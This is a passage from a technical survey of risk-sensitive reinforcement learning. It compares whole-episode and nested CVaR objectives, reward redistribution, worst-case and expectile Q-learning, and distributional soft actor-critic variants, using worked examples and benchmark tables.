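Moghimi and Ku prove that the inner stage converges to the best policy for a fixed h when there are finitely many states and actions. The state includes the reward so far, so this implies a finite horizon and a finite set of possible rewards. The policy must have a separate parameter for every state-action pair, and the updates must use the natural policy gradient, which corrects the gradient for how the policy is parameterised. The proof also assumes exact action values, so it does not cover a neural critic learning from a replay buffer.

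Their theorem about the full alternation shows that the risk measure never gets worse from one round to the next and that its value converges. For parameterised policies, the gradient also comes arbitrarily close to zero along the way. The theorem does not guarantee that the final policy is the best one, and the lottery is a counterexample to any such guarantee.

With α = 0.4, always gambling at A gives a CVaR of 1.5, and always taking the sure 1 gives a CVaR of 1. If the current policy takes the sure 1, the outer stage sets y = 1. The sure reward never falls below y, so the inner stage keeps it, and the alternation stays at the policy with the lower CVaR.

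An actor that can mix the two actions may still settle on the worse policy. As the probability of gambling rises from 0 to 0.4, the CVaR falls from 1 to 0.75, then rises to 1.5 as the probability increases further. An actor that starts by gambling half the time would reach the best policy, while one that starts at 30% would drift to the sure reward. Running the method from several starting policies, or trying several thresholds, would be a sensible precaution.

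### Trading, HIV treatment and simulated robots

Moghimi and Ku first compared their method with the per-state rule in a trading simulation. The agent buys and sells an asset whose price fluctuates around a long-term mean, pays transaction costs, and incurs a penalty for any inventory left at the end. The baseline for TD3-CVaR, the CVaR version of TD3-SRM, was a distributional soft actor-critic that applies CVaR separately in each state. Both used α = 0.2 and trained for 500,000 steps with five random seeds, and the evaluation used 10,000 simulated episodes.

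The two methods reached similar CVaR at α = 0.2, so the whole-episode method, TD3-CVaR, had no clear advantage on the measure it was designed to optimise, but it had the higher mean return. The algorithms also differ in other ways, including the entropy bonus. To isolate the effect of the objective, Moghimi and Ku trained TD3 with an exponentially weighted spectral measure, once for the whole episode and once per state. The per-state version was again more conservative and had lower expected returns.

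Their HIV simulator is more random. An agent chooses drug doses for 50 periods of 20 days each, and the drugs' effectiveness varies between periods. The objective gave 40% of the weight to the mean and 60% to CVaR at α = 0.1. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100, TD3 with the whole-episode objective had a mean of 100 and a CVaR of 54. The per-state soft actor-critic reached 88 and 31. AC-SRM also optimises the whole episode but reached only 55 and 16, so the underlying algorithm seems to matter at least as much as the objective.

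The robot tasks show this more clearly. Moghimi and Ku added random penalties to three simulated walking and running tasks. In HalfCheetah, for example, each step above a speed limit has a 0.1 probability of a penalty of 70. The risk-sensitive agents' objective put 20% of the weight on the mean and 80% on CVaR at α = 0.2. Each entry below gives the normalised mean and then the CVaR, averaged over five seeds.

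| Algorithm and objective | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, mean only | 82 / 76 | 100 / 95 | 82 / 67 |
| TD3, whole-episode | 98 / 93 | 101 / 99 | 97 / 94 |
| AC, mean only | 67 / 40 | 105 / 105 | 97 / 85 |
| AC, whole-episode | 92 / 89 | 99 / 97 | 90 / 85 |
| Distributional SAC, mean only | 81 / 68 | 62 / 53 | 76 / 31 |
| Distributional SAC, per-state | 79 / 70 | 54 / 47 | 80 / 27 |

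The whole-episode objective improved TD3 in HalfCheetah and Walker2D and made little difference in Hopper. According to the text, AC-SRM also improved results in HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but in Walker2D its mean is lower than that of the mean-only version and its CVaR is practically the same.

Whole-episode TD3 beats the per-state soft actor-critic by a wide margin in all three tasks, but this is weak evidence against the per-state rule because ordinary TD3 also has a higher CVaR than the per-state agent in each. Comparing the two versions of TD3 is a fairer test of the whole-episode objective, and shows CVaR gains of 17, 4 and 27 points. The size of the largest gain is uncertain, given five seeds and standard deviations of about 11 in Walker2D. The mean also improved, so the objective may have helped partly by making the tasks easier to learn.

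Moghimi and Ku also adapted the framework to fixed datasets, where tail estimates are harder to learn.

### Rewards that arrive before the end

Q-learning can optimise the threshold objective without an actor by learning the expected shortfall, L, directly. But the recursion for L contains no reward term. Rewards only change the threshold, and the shortfall appears only at the end of the episode, so the agent gets no feedback until then.

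In a task that never ends, this feedback never arrives, and Muni and colleagues show that L = 0 everywhere is then the only bounded solution of the recursion, whatever the true shortfalls are. The correct solution is unbounded because the shortfall grows with the threshold. Bäuerle and Ott's theory handles this by restricting the search to a special class of unbounded functions, but it is unclear how to keep a neural network within that class.

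Muni and colleagues therefore learn how much the agent can reduce the initial shortfall. Adding y₊ to the objective does not change which policy is best, and it lets the program pay out the reduction step by step:

r̃ = y₊ − (y − r)₊

Here y is the current remaining threshold. A reward of 3 counts in full if the agent still needs 5, counts as 2 if it needs 2, and counts as 0 if it needs nothing. A loss counts only as far as it leaves the agent below the threshold. The new Bellman equation is

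V(s, y) = max over a of { r̃ + γE[V(s′, (y − r)/γ)] }

and the best CVaR from the start state s₀ is the maximum over y of y − y₊/α + V(s₀, y)/α.

In the paper's example, an agent starts with a threshold of 0 and receives rewards of 1, −3 and 1, with γ = 0.5. The redistributed rewards are 0, −1 and 1. The first reward becomes 0 because the threshold is already met, but it offsets part of the loss that follows. The discounted sum of the redistributed rewards is −0.25, which is minus the shortfall of the total return.

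Muni and colleagues prove that the new operator is a γ-contraction on all bounded functions, so value iteration converges from any bounded starting guess. They also show that thresholds beyond the largest possible return can be clipped without loss, so the method's extra variable is bounded, which was the attraction of the risk-level approach. A single run with a grid of thresholds then covers every α. The final search compares all thresholds on the grid, so it doesn't get stuck the way an alternating method can.

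Rounding thresholds to the grid introduces an error. If all rewards have the same sign, which adding a constant can ensure, rounding in one direction gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding in the other gives an upper bound. When no reward is positive, for example, rounding y up gives the lower bound. With grid spacing Δ, each bound is within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the best CVaR. This guarantee can be loose for small α. If rewards are at most 10 in absolute value and γ = 0.95, a grid of 5,000 thresholds has a spacing of 0.08, and the guarantee only limits the error at α = 0.05 to about 30.

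The Q-learning version updates every threshold on the grid from each observed transition, using the relabelling described earlier, so the agent does not have to experience every threshold in every state. It converges to the optimum for the grid if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

The tests used a small grid world in which a robot is penalised 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slips in an unintended direction. With 5,000 thresholds and ten seeds, both value iteration and Q-learning achieved a higher CVaR than a risk-neutral policy at small α. Their results differed slightly for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer path. The upper and lower bounds also converged as the discretisation became finer. These results support the theory, but they do not show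 how much the redistributed rewards speed up learning, because no agent was trained on the original sparse rewards for comparison.

A distributional critic needs redistribution less. Moghimi and Ku's critic trains on the ordinary reward at every step and applies the threshold only afterwards, so it gets early feedback without redistribution. Redistribution should help most when a critic learns the expected shortfall as a single number.

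Muni and colleagues also describe other recent value-based methods. Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) combined state augmentation with distributional dynamic programming to cover a broad class of objectives, including whole-episode risk measures. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2026) proposed another distributional Bellman equation for whole-episode risk, but its learning signal is still sparse. Kim and Min's (2026) method learns a tail value and a tail probability and combines them into a recursion for CVaR. It needs two function approximators and applies only to finite horizons. Reward redistribution works for infinite horizons but has so far been tested only with tables of values rather than neural networks.

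## Applying a risk measure at every step

The nested objective, which applies a risk measure ρ at every step, has a Bellman equation that needs no record of past rewards. Learning from stored transitions is difficult because each transition contains only one outcome, while ρ depends on the distribution of possible outcomes.

### The nested Bellman equation

Ruszczyński derived the equation in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), for finite horizons and for discounted problems that never end. For returns it reads

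Q(s, a) = ρ(r + γV(s′)), with V(s′) = max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Only the reward and the next state are random inside ρ.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step, and after each step it breaks down permanently with probability 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the mean return V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9V, which gives V = 5.26. Applying CVaR at every step with α = 0.5 doubles the weight of the breakdown to 0.2, so V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8V, which gives V = 3.57. Lowering α to 0.1 raises the weight to 1, so V = 1.

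The equation has exactly one solution because ρ is monotone and translation-invariant. If two guesses, V and W, differ by at most D in any state, then r + γV never exceeds r + γW + γD. Monotonicity implies that ρ(r + γV) is at most ρ(r + γW + γD), and translation invariance moves the constant γD outside ρ. The same holds with V and W exchanged, and choosing the best action can't widen the gap, so the guesses differ by at most γD after one update. *Semismooth Newton Methods for Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this contraction to build faster solvers.

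Monotonicity also explains why the best policy depends only on the current state. Raising V(s′) never lowers Q(s, a), so the best plan from s continues with the best plan from each s′, whatever happened earlier. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) notes that Ruszczyński assumed coherent measures, but that the key step of his proof needs only monotonicity and a condition for exchanging the risk measure with the choice of action. Nested VaR therefore has a Bellman equation, although VaR is not coherent.

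### Worst-case Q-learning

The most extreme choice of ρ is the worst possible outcome. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version of Q-learning for it that minimises the worst-case discounted cost. *SQT* (2024) writes out the update, here with c for the cost:

Q(s, a) ← max{ Q(s, a), c + γ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

The update raises the stored value to the worst target so far and never lowers it. It uses no averaging or step size, and the number of times a transition appears in the replay buffer makes no difference. The estimates have to start low, because one that starts too high never comes down.

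Under this rule, a single rare event can determine an action's estimated cost. Suppose an action usually costs 1 but costs 100 one time in 10,000, for an average of about 1.01. The estimate is 1 until the accident happens and 100 permanently afterwards, at which point the agent would prefer an action that always costs 99. The chance of having seen the accident after 10,000 tries is 63%, so two agents with equal experience can have estimates of 1 and 100 for the same action. A faulty sensor reading or a single overestimate by a neural network would also raise the estimate permanently. And if every action carries some tiny risk of the same disaster, the criterion rates careful and careless actions equally.

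*Replay For Safety* (2021) cites work by Gaskett (2003) in which the worst-case criterion was so pessimistic that it did more harm than good in some situations. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, by Mihatsch and Neuneier, describes this criterion as typically too restrictive. Heger also proposed a softer criterion under which extremely rare scenarios have no effect on the policy, according to *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014).

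Nested CVaR approaches the worst case as α goes to 0, but its learning guarantees do not extend to that limit. The guarantees in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) depend on 1/α, which grows without bound as α shrinks, so the paper uses a separate algorithm for the worst case.

### Entropic risk, nested and over the whole episode

The entropic risk measure turns the nested equation into

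V(s) = max over a of −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λ(r + γV(s′)))]

Entropic risk lacks positive homogeneity, so it is not coherent, but it is monotone and translation-invariant and the contraction argument applies unchanged.

Without discounting, the nested and whole-episode values are equal because the exponential at one step cancels the logarithm at the next. In the earlier lottery, the agent reaches either B, worth 10, or A, where it receives 0 or 4 with equal probability. At λ = 1, the gamble at A is worth 0.675, and using that value in the equation for the start state gives 1.37. Applying the measure once to the three possible totals also gives 1.37.

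With a discount, the nested and whole-episode objectives no longer match, because discounting makes the whole-episode objective less cautious at later steps but doesn't change the nested objective's caution. If γ = 0.9 applies to everything after the first step, the nested value is 1.30 and the whole-episode value is 1.36. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) drops the discount for tasks with no fixed end.

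### Why CVaR is hard to learn from single transitions

An ordinary critic can learn from one next state at a time because the average of many one-sample targets is the mean. The CVaR of a single number is that number, so averaging one-sample CVaRs also gives the mean, and the critic learns a risk-neutral value.

A method that learns from samples needs a loss whose expected value is lowest at the desired quantity. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if such a loss exists. The mean is elicitable through the squared error and VaR through the quantile loss, but CVaR is not elicitable.

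CVaR is not elicitable because it can give two distributions the same value and their mixture a different one. If a number y minimises the expected loss under two distributions, it also minimises the loss under any mixture of them, so an elicitable measure that gives both distributions the same value must give their mixture that value too. At α = 0.5, a sure 1 has a CVaR of 1. A gamble that pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise also has a CVaR of 1, since its worst half is an equal mix of 0 and 2. An equal mixture of the sure 1 and the gamble pays 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8, and its CVaR is 0.75.

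Luo and Delage state that expectiles, a family that includes the mean, are the only elicitable coherent risk measures. CVaR is elicitable jointly with VaR, meaning that a single loss is minimized at the correct pair. Entropic risk is also elicitable, and its loss leads to the update Q ← Q + ζ(1 − exp(−λδ)), where ζ is the step size and δ is the target minus the current estimate. At λ = 1, a target 5 above the estimate raises Q by 0.99ζ, while a target 5 below lowers it by 147ζ. A target 50 below would lower it by about 5 × 10²¹ζ, so λ has to suit the scale of the returns.

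*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2026) describes two other ways around the problem. One is to treat the threshold in the CVaR formula as part of the action, so that the agent searches over thresholds along with actions. With the threshold fixed, a single transition gives an unbiased target.

Their preferred approach changes the risk measure to the expected value of the worst of N sampled next states. If the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the expected worst of two draws is 10 × 0.81 = 8.1, compared with a mean of 9. This measure is coherent, and one batch of N draws gives an unbiased estimate of it. But the method needs several next states drawn from the same state and action, which a simulator can provide and a replay buffer usually can't.

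### The expectile update

An expectile generalises the mean by weighting squared errors differently on each side. It has its own level, τ here (Luo and Delage call it α), and is the y that minimises

(1 − τ) E[(y − X)₊²] + τ E[(X − y)₊²]

The expectile at level τ is the value y at which the expected amount by which outcomes fall below y, multiplied by 1 − τ, equals the expected amount by which they exceed y, multiplied by τ. It is the mean at τ = 1/2 and approaches the worst outcome as τ approaches 0. If the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the expectile at τ = 0.1 is 5, while CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0. If the good outcome doubled to 20, the expectile would rise to 10 but CVaR would stay at 0. The expectile is harder to interpret, because it has no simple reading as the average of some fraction of bad cases.

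With δ = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a), the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 2ζ · τδ if δ ≥ 0, and Q(s, a) + 2ζ · (1 − τ)δ if δ < 0

Suppose Q = 5, τ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1. A target of 10 raises Q by 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.1, and a target of 0 lowers it by 0.9. Targets of 10 are nine times as common as targets of 0, so the updates average to zero at Q = 5, which is the correct expectile.

### Learning VaR and CVaR at two speeds

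The joint loss for VaR and CVaR is not convex, and its gradient for each estimate contains extra factors that can make training unstable. Luo and Delage drop those factors. Their critic keeps one estimate, q, of VaR and another, Q, of CVaR, and updates both from the same target y = r + γV(s′):

q ← q − ζ_q (1{y < q} − α)

Q ← Q − ζ_Q (Q − q + (q − y)₊/α)

The first line is quantile regression. The second moves Q towards q − (q − y)₊/α, which is the threshold formula for CVaR with the expectation replaced by a single sample.

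For example, let α = 0.2, q = 5, Q = 0, ζ_q = 0.1 and ζ_Q = 0.01. A target of −5 lies below q, so q falls by 0.1 × 0.8 to 4.92. The sample formula gives 5 − 10/0.2 = −45, and Q moves 1% of the way there, to −0.45. A target of 8 would instead raise q to 5.02 and Q to 0.05. The −45 is far below the observed target of −5 because the formula divides the shortfall below q by α. The average over many samples is right, but individual samples are noisier when α is small. At α = 0.05, the same observation would give −195.

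The formula gives CVaR only if q is already VaR, so q has to learn faster than Q. Luo and Delage prove that both estimates converge for a fixed policy if the ratio of their learning rates, ζ_Q/ζ_q, goes to 0. The proof also requires that the estimates stay bounded, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that rewards have a bounded probability density. Their experiments instead used fixed learning rates, with q learning only four to ten times as fast as Q.

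### An actor that ignores the reweighting

The exact policy gradient for a nested coherent measure needs episodes with distorted transition probabilities, and finding the distortion usually means solving a constrained optimisation problem at every step. Luo and Delage replace the exact gradient with a surrogate:

∇_θ Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π_θ(a|s) Q(s, a)

Here Q is the nested value of the current policy, held fixed when taking the gradient, and d can be any distribution over states that gives every state some weight. The update makes better actions more likely in each state separately and doesn't need distorted episodes.

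Tang and colleagues' actor also improves each state separately, but with no guarantee about the overall result, because CVaR of the full return has no recursion like the nested Bellman equation. The nested value does provide this guarantee. If the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state when judged by the old Q, then by monotonicity, applying the nested Bellman equation with the new policy cannot lower Q. Repeated application leads to the new policy's own values, which are therefore at least as high as the old ones everywhere.

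The theorem shows that the values converge to the optimum for a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each state and action. It assumes exact Q-values, finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a step size of at most (1 − γ)/5. It gives no rate of convergence. At γ = 0.999, the largest permitted step size is 0.0002, but the table-based experiments used policy learning rates of 0.005 and 0.0005. Their rewards also ranged well beyond 0 to 1.

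The full algorithm works from a replay buffer:

1. The agent acts and stores each transition (s, a, r, s′).
2. The program draws a batch and computes V(s′) as the average of Q(s′, a′) over the policy's actions, using slowly changing copies of the actor and the critic.
3. The critic takes an expectile step, or a VaR and a CVaR step.
4. The actor takes a surrogate step at the stored states, summing over every possible action.

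The actor never uses the stored action, so data from old policies need no importance weights. With continuous actions, ten sampled actions replace the sum. Averaging over the policy's actions outside the risk measure keeps the agent's own exploration from counting as risk.

### Mazes, a lander and a pendulum

Luo and Delage tested both versions on four tasks in which cautious behaviour is easy to recognise, with ten training runs each. In a maze, the shortest path crosses a square with a noisy reward, centred on −1 and clipped between −20 and 20. About a quarter of the draws hit the lower limit, so the CVaR of the square's reward at α = 0.1 is −20. In a cliff walk, each safe step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100, and sideways moves near the edge have a 10% or 20% chance of slipping. Both versions learned the longer, safer path in both tasks at τ = 0.05 and α = 0.1. An earlier on-policy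 expectile method by Jiang and colleagues (2024) also learned it, but more slowly. The maze does not distinguish the nested objective from the whole-episode one, because nearly all its randomness comes from a single square.

The other two tasks use neural networks and add noise to the reward at every step in one region. In the lunar lander task, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, clipped at ±6, and applies in the right half of the screen. In the pendulum task, the reward is 1 per step, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, clipped at ±20, and applies whenever the cart is more than 0.01 to the right of centre.

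| Task | Expectile version | CVaR version |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | τ = 0.3; more time on the quiet side and a better tail than the risk-neutral version | α = 0.9; cautious, but slightly worse overall than the risk-neutral version |
| Pendulum | τ = 0.4; more time in the quiet region | α = 0.9; more time in the quiet region |

The on-policy expectile method failed to learn a reasonable policy in either task within the same number of steps, and an on-policy CVaR method by Coache and colleagues (2023) did poorly throughout. These comparisons support the off-policy design, though they don't separate the effect of the replay buffer from that of differences in the updates. Luo and Delage measured the tail as the average of the three worst returns among 15 test episodes. They used this whole-episode measure because the nested value is hard to measure directly, so the results show that the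 learned policies were cautious, but not whether they were close to the nested optimum.

They note that the critic updates work only for expectiles and CVaR, and that the CVaR version was hard to tune on the lander because it has to coordinate three learning speeds. They also found that both versions got worse in the neural-network tasks when the level was too small. They suggest this happens because the agent reacts to its own lack of knowledge early in training and explores too little.

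### How caution compounds

Compounding may be another reason. Suppose each step gives an independent Gaussian reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, without discounting. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of each reward is 1.755 standard deviations below its mean. The nested objective subtracts this amount at every step, so its value after n steps is n(1 − 1.755). Over a whole episode, high and low rewards partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total reward grows only with √n. The CVaR of the total is therefore n − 1.755√n.

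| Steps | Nested value | Whole-episode CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 10 | −7.6 | 4.5 |
| 100 | −75.5 | 82.5 |

An agent with the nested objective would choose a guaranteed return of 0 over the 100 steps, although even the worst tenth of episodes average 82.5.

The pendulum task shows the same effect at a seemingly mild risk level. At α = 0.9, CVaR discards only the best tenth of outcomes, but for the clipped noise this lowers the average by 1.86 per step, which is more than the reward of 1. Balancing in the noisy region then has a value of −0.86 per step, so the agent would do better to let the pendulum fall and end the episode. By contrast, the total reward over 300 steps in that region has a mean of 300 and a whole-episode CVaR of about 67 even at α = 0.2. In the experiment the agent could move to the quiet region, but an agent early in training that cannot yet control the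 cart might learn to let the pendulum fall.

Compounding can also make learning harder. Ruszczyński and Zhang's upper bound on their method's regret (its total loss during learning relative to the best policy) contains the factor Nᴴ⁻¹, where N is the batch size and H is the number of steps per episode. With two draws per batch and 20 steps, this factor is 524,288. The bound may be loose, and they tested the method only on an assignment problem and a short bandit problem.

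Defenders of nested measures can answer that the risk level is adjustable. In the Gaussian example, setting α to about 0.91 at each step gives the same value over 100 steps as whole-episode CVaR at 0.1. Ruszczyński and Zhang also allow a mixture of the mean and the worst of N draws, which the user can make as mild as they like. Caution at each step is also partly intended when intermediate outcomes matter as well as the total.

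This answer works best when the steps are real accounting periods, such as the years of a pension fund. In robotics, the control frequency often sets the step length. If an engineer splits each step of the Gaussian example into four, keeping the total mean and variance the same, the nested penalty per unit of time doubles at the same α. The right α therefore depends on the episode length and the control frequency, and has to be tuned again when either changes.

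## Tail objectives combined with soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic rewards an agent for acting randomly, while a tail objective penalises uncertain outcomes. Two research groups gave soft actor-critic a distributional critic, and both called the result Distributional Soft Actor-Critic (DSAC). *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (Duan, Guan and colleagues, 2020) learns a Gaussian return distribution, mainly to estimate the mean more accurately. *DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trains the actor on a risk measure, using a critic that learns quantiles. Below, "Gaussian DSAC" refers to the first algorithm and "quantile DSAC" to the second.

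### The soft distributional target

Both critics learn the distribution of the soft return, which adds soft actor-critic's entropy bonuses to the rewards:

Z(s, a) = r₀ + γ(r₁ − β log π(a₁|s₁)) + γ²(r₂ − β log π(a₂|s₂)) + …

The first action has no bonus here because the actor's loss adds it separately. Everything after r₀ equals γ times the soft return from the next state and action, plus the bonus for that action. This gives

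Z(s, a) =ᴰ r + γ(Z(s′, a′) − β log π(a′|s′)), with a′ drawn from π(·|s′)

For one stored transition and one sampled a′, log π(a′|s′) is a known number, so the entropy bonus shifts the whole target distribution without changing its shape. With a reward of 1, γ = 0.9, β = 0.2 and log π(a′|s′) = −1.5, next-state quantiles of 4 and 10 become 4.87 and 10.27. To prove that repeated updates converge for a fixed policy, Duan and colleagues count the bonus as part of the reward, which turns the equation into the ordinary distributional Bellman equation.

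### Gaussian DSAC and overestimation

Gaussian DSAC's critic outputs a mean Q and a standard deviation σ. To form a target y, the program draws a random value of Z(s′, a′) from the target critic's Gaussian. The critic then minimises the negative log-likelihood of y:

(y − Q)²/(2σ²) + log σ

Gradient descent moves Q in proportion to (y − Q)/σ² and σ in proportion to ((y − Q)² − σ²)/σ³. Both updates average to zero when Q is the mean of the targets and σ² is their variance, so the loss avoids the bias of the 2-Wasserstein loss described earlier. In the rare-failure example, it would give the correct standard deviation of 2.7, whereas the 2-Wasserstein loss gave 0.9.

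Duan and colleagues chose this critic to reduce overestimation. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and the critic's error on each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.5. An agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate passes this error back to earlier states. The Gaussian loss divides each update of Q by σ², and they show that it divides the upward bias from a single update by the same factor. They also keep σ at 1 or above so that the bias per update can't exceed an ordinary critic's.

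Dividing by σ² also shrinks the correct part of the update, which weakens this argument. The estimate still settles where y − Q averages zero, and that average includes the inflated targets. But the division can help by slowing the spread of errors and by reducing the influence of noisy states on the network's shared weights.

Duan and colleagues compared their algorithm with soft actor-critic on simulated robots, with five training runs per task. They also tested soft actor-critic with a single critic instead of the usual two. The bias columns give the error in Q as a percentage of its true value.

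| Task | Return, Gaussian DSAC | Return, SAC | Bias, Gaussian DSAC | Bias, SAC | Bias, single-critic SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 10,824 | 9,019 | +5.3% | −10.2% | +15.9% |
| Ant | 9,547 | 7,856 | +3.5% | −4.1% | +9.2% |
| Walker2d | 6,920 | 5,878 | +17.7% | −1.5% | +943.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 17,479 | 17,300 | −0.3% | −1.0% | +1.6% |

Gaussian DSAC estimated Q-values more accurately than the single critic in all four tasks. But in Walker2d, standard soft actor-critic had a much smaller bias than Gaussian DSAC and still a lower return, so accurate Q-values can't fully explain Gaussian DSAC's higher returns.

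### DSAC-T's three refinements

The same group later found that Gaussian DSAC sometimes learned unstably and needed its rewards rescaled for each task. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* presents a new version, DSAC-T, with three changes:

- The update of Q uses the mean target r + γ(Q(s′, a′) − β log π(a′|s′)) in place of the randomly drawn y.
- The program trains two Gaussian critics and builds the target from the one with the lower mean at (s′, a′). The actor likewise uses the lower of the two means.
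- In the update of σ, the program clips y to within three average standard deviations of Q, where the first version used a fixed limit. It also multiplies the loss by the average variance, so that the units of reward matter less.

On Humanoid, DSAC-T reached an average return of 10,829, against 9,335 for soft actor-critic and 9,074 for its own first version. In this comparison, the first version beat soft actor-critic on only two of twelve tasks, although it had won every comparison in the original paper. The second paper used newer versions of the tasks and smaller networks, so the benefit of a Gaussian critic may depend on such details.

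The second critic seems very important. The first version, which has one critic, overestimated Q in ten of the twelve tasks. In Hopper it overestimated Q by 2,172, while DSAC-T's error was −7. Removing either the second critic or the mean target from DSAC-T made learning less stable and lowered returns, and *FastDSAC* keeps both.

None of these results concerns risk. The reported score for each run is the highest return among the test evaluations in the last tenth of training, which does not measure how the policy performs in bad episodes. Duan and colleagues mention that the actor could maximise a low percentile of the Gaussian, but in their experiments they train it on the mean.

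Clipping would make such a percentile unreliable for rare failures. Suppose an action returns −100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so the mean is −1 and the true standard deviation is 9.95. The failure lies 99 below the mean, far outside three standard deviations, so clipping reduces the estimated σ. If σ for this action is typical of the batch, the clipping limit then falls too, which reduces σ further until it settles at about 1.04. At α = 0.01, the Gaussian formula for CVaR then gives −3.8 instead of the true −100. Even with the true standard deviation, the formula would give only −27.5, because the distribution has two peaks.

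### Quantile DSAC and the CVaR actor

Quantile DSAC needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. As *OVD-Explorer* (2023) describes it, the algorithm trains two critics with the quantile Huber loss on the errors

δ = r + γ(min(Z¹_{u′}(s′, a′), Z²_{u′}(s′, a′)) − β log π(a′|s′)) − Z_u(s, a)

where Z¹ and Z² are the target critics and the loss covers every pair of levels u and u′. The risk-neutral actor uses the ordinary soft actor-critic loss, with Q computed as the average of the quantiles. For a risk-averse actor, CVaR replaces that average:

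minimise E[β log π(a|s) − CVaR_α(Z(s, a))]

The gradient passes through the action as before, but only the tail quantiles contribute to it. If the actor can assign any probabilities to a small set of actions, the optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(CVaR_α/β). Suppose one action returns 0 or 10 with equal probability and another always returns 4. At β = 1, the first action has a probability of 0.73 under the mean objective and 0.018 under CVaR at α = 0.5. The actor still explores, but it chooses actions with better tails more often.

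CVaR is one of several possible risk measures. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) describes quantile DSAC as using a distortion function, which reweights the quantiles. The paper notes that quantile DSAC learns only one risk setting at a time. Its own method makes the risk parameter adjustable after training, as Tang and colleagues did for their driving agent.

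In the 2025 journal version of *DSAC*, Ma and colleagues report that the algorithm outperformed its baselines on various continuous-control tasks and improved performance in both risk-neutral and risk-sensitive settings. Moghimi and Ku used quantile DSAC as a baseline and found less consistent benefits. In their HIV simulator, replacing the mean objective with a mixture of mean and CVaR raised the normalised mean from 81 to 88 and the CVaR from 28 to 31. The improvement is uncertain because the standard deviations across the five training runs were about 14 to 17 for the means and 9 to 11 for the CVaRs. In the robot tasks described earlier, a similar change raised CVaR slightly in HalfCheetah but lowered it in Hopper and Walker2D.

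### Pessimism about critics and aversion to risk

There are several ways to take the lower of two critics' return distributions, and they produce different tails. Suppose one critic predicts returns of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the other predicts 4 or 5.

| Rule for the target | Returns kept | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the distribution with the lower mean (DSAC-T) | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
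| Keep the lower value at each quantile level (quantile DSAC) | 0, 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pool all the returns and drop the highest | 0, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.3 |

DSAC-T's rule discards the worse tail here because the critic that predicts it has the higher mean. The quantile-by-quantile rule keeps the worse prediction at every level, so the resulting distribution matches neither critic's and has a lower mean than both.

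Truncated quantile critics drops the highest quantile estimates from the critic's target because they are the most likely to be inflated. Dropping more of them corrects more strongly for overestimation. The actor still maximises the average of all the quantiles.

Truncation is meant to correct overestimation, but it is numerically close to risk aversion. If critics correctly predicted the ten returns from the earlier CVaR example, dropping the highest one would lower their mean from 6 to 3.3, which is the CVaR at α = 0.9. Truncation therefore penalises a real chance of a very good outcome along with the critics' errors, and more data would not change that. But the number of dropped quantiles can't replace α, because the number that best corrects overestimation is unrelated to how much risk an operator will accept.

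### How entropy bonuses distort the tail

When the actor applies CVaR to the soft return, variation in the entropy bonuses contributes to the measured risk. Suppose an action leads to one of two equally likely successors. Neither gives any reward, but the entropy bonus is 0 in one and 2 in the other. The soft return has a mean of 1 and a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5. The action therefore counts as risky, even though its reward is certain to be 0.

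The entropy bonus can also mask a real risk. Suppose one successor state gives a reward of −2 and a bonus of 2, and the other gives zero for both. The soft return is always 0, so its CVaR is 0 at every α, while the CVaR of the reward at α = 0.5 is −2. This can plausibly happen in practice, because soft actor-critic acts most randomly where its actions differ least in value. After a robot has fallen and can't get up, every action may be equally useless, so the policy receives large bonuses for choosing at random.

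Moghimi and Ku point to this mixing of reward and entropy to explain why adding a risk measure to an entropy-based critic can make performance worse. They argue that risk adjustments are meaningful only for the reward, and suggest estimating reward and entropy separately. One way to do this is to train a distributional critic for reward and an ordinary critic for entropy:

Z_r(s, a) =ᴰ r + γZ_r(s′, a′)

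E(s, a) = γ𝔼[E(s′, a′) − log π(a′|s′)]

The actor then minimises

𝔼[β log π(a|s) − CVaR_α(Z_r(s, a)) − βE(s, a)]

With β = 1, the first example scores 0 + 1 = 1 before adding the current action's entropy bonus, so the harmless difference in entropy no longer counts as risk. The second scores −2 + 1 = −1, so the entropy bonus no longer hides the loss.

Moghimi and Ku left separate estimation to future work, and their results support the diagnosis only indirectly. They suggest that the drop in Hopper and Walker2D may also occur because a per-state risk measure becomes too conservative over long episodes. A direct test would train quantile DSAC with and without separate critics, keeping everything else the same. The effect should also depend on β, since small bonuses can't change the tail much.

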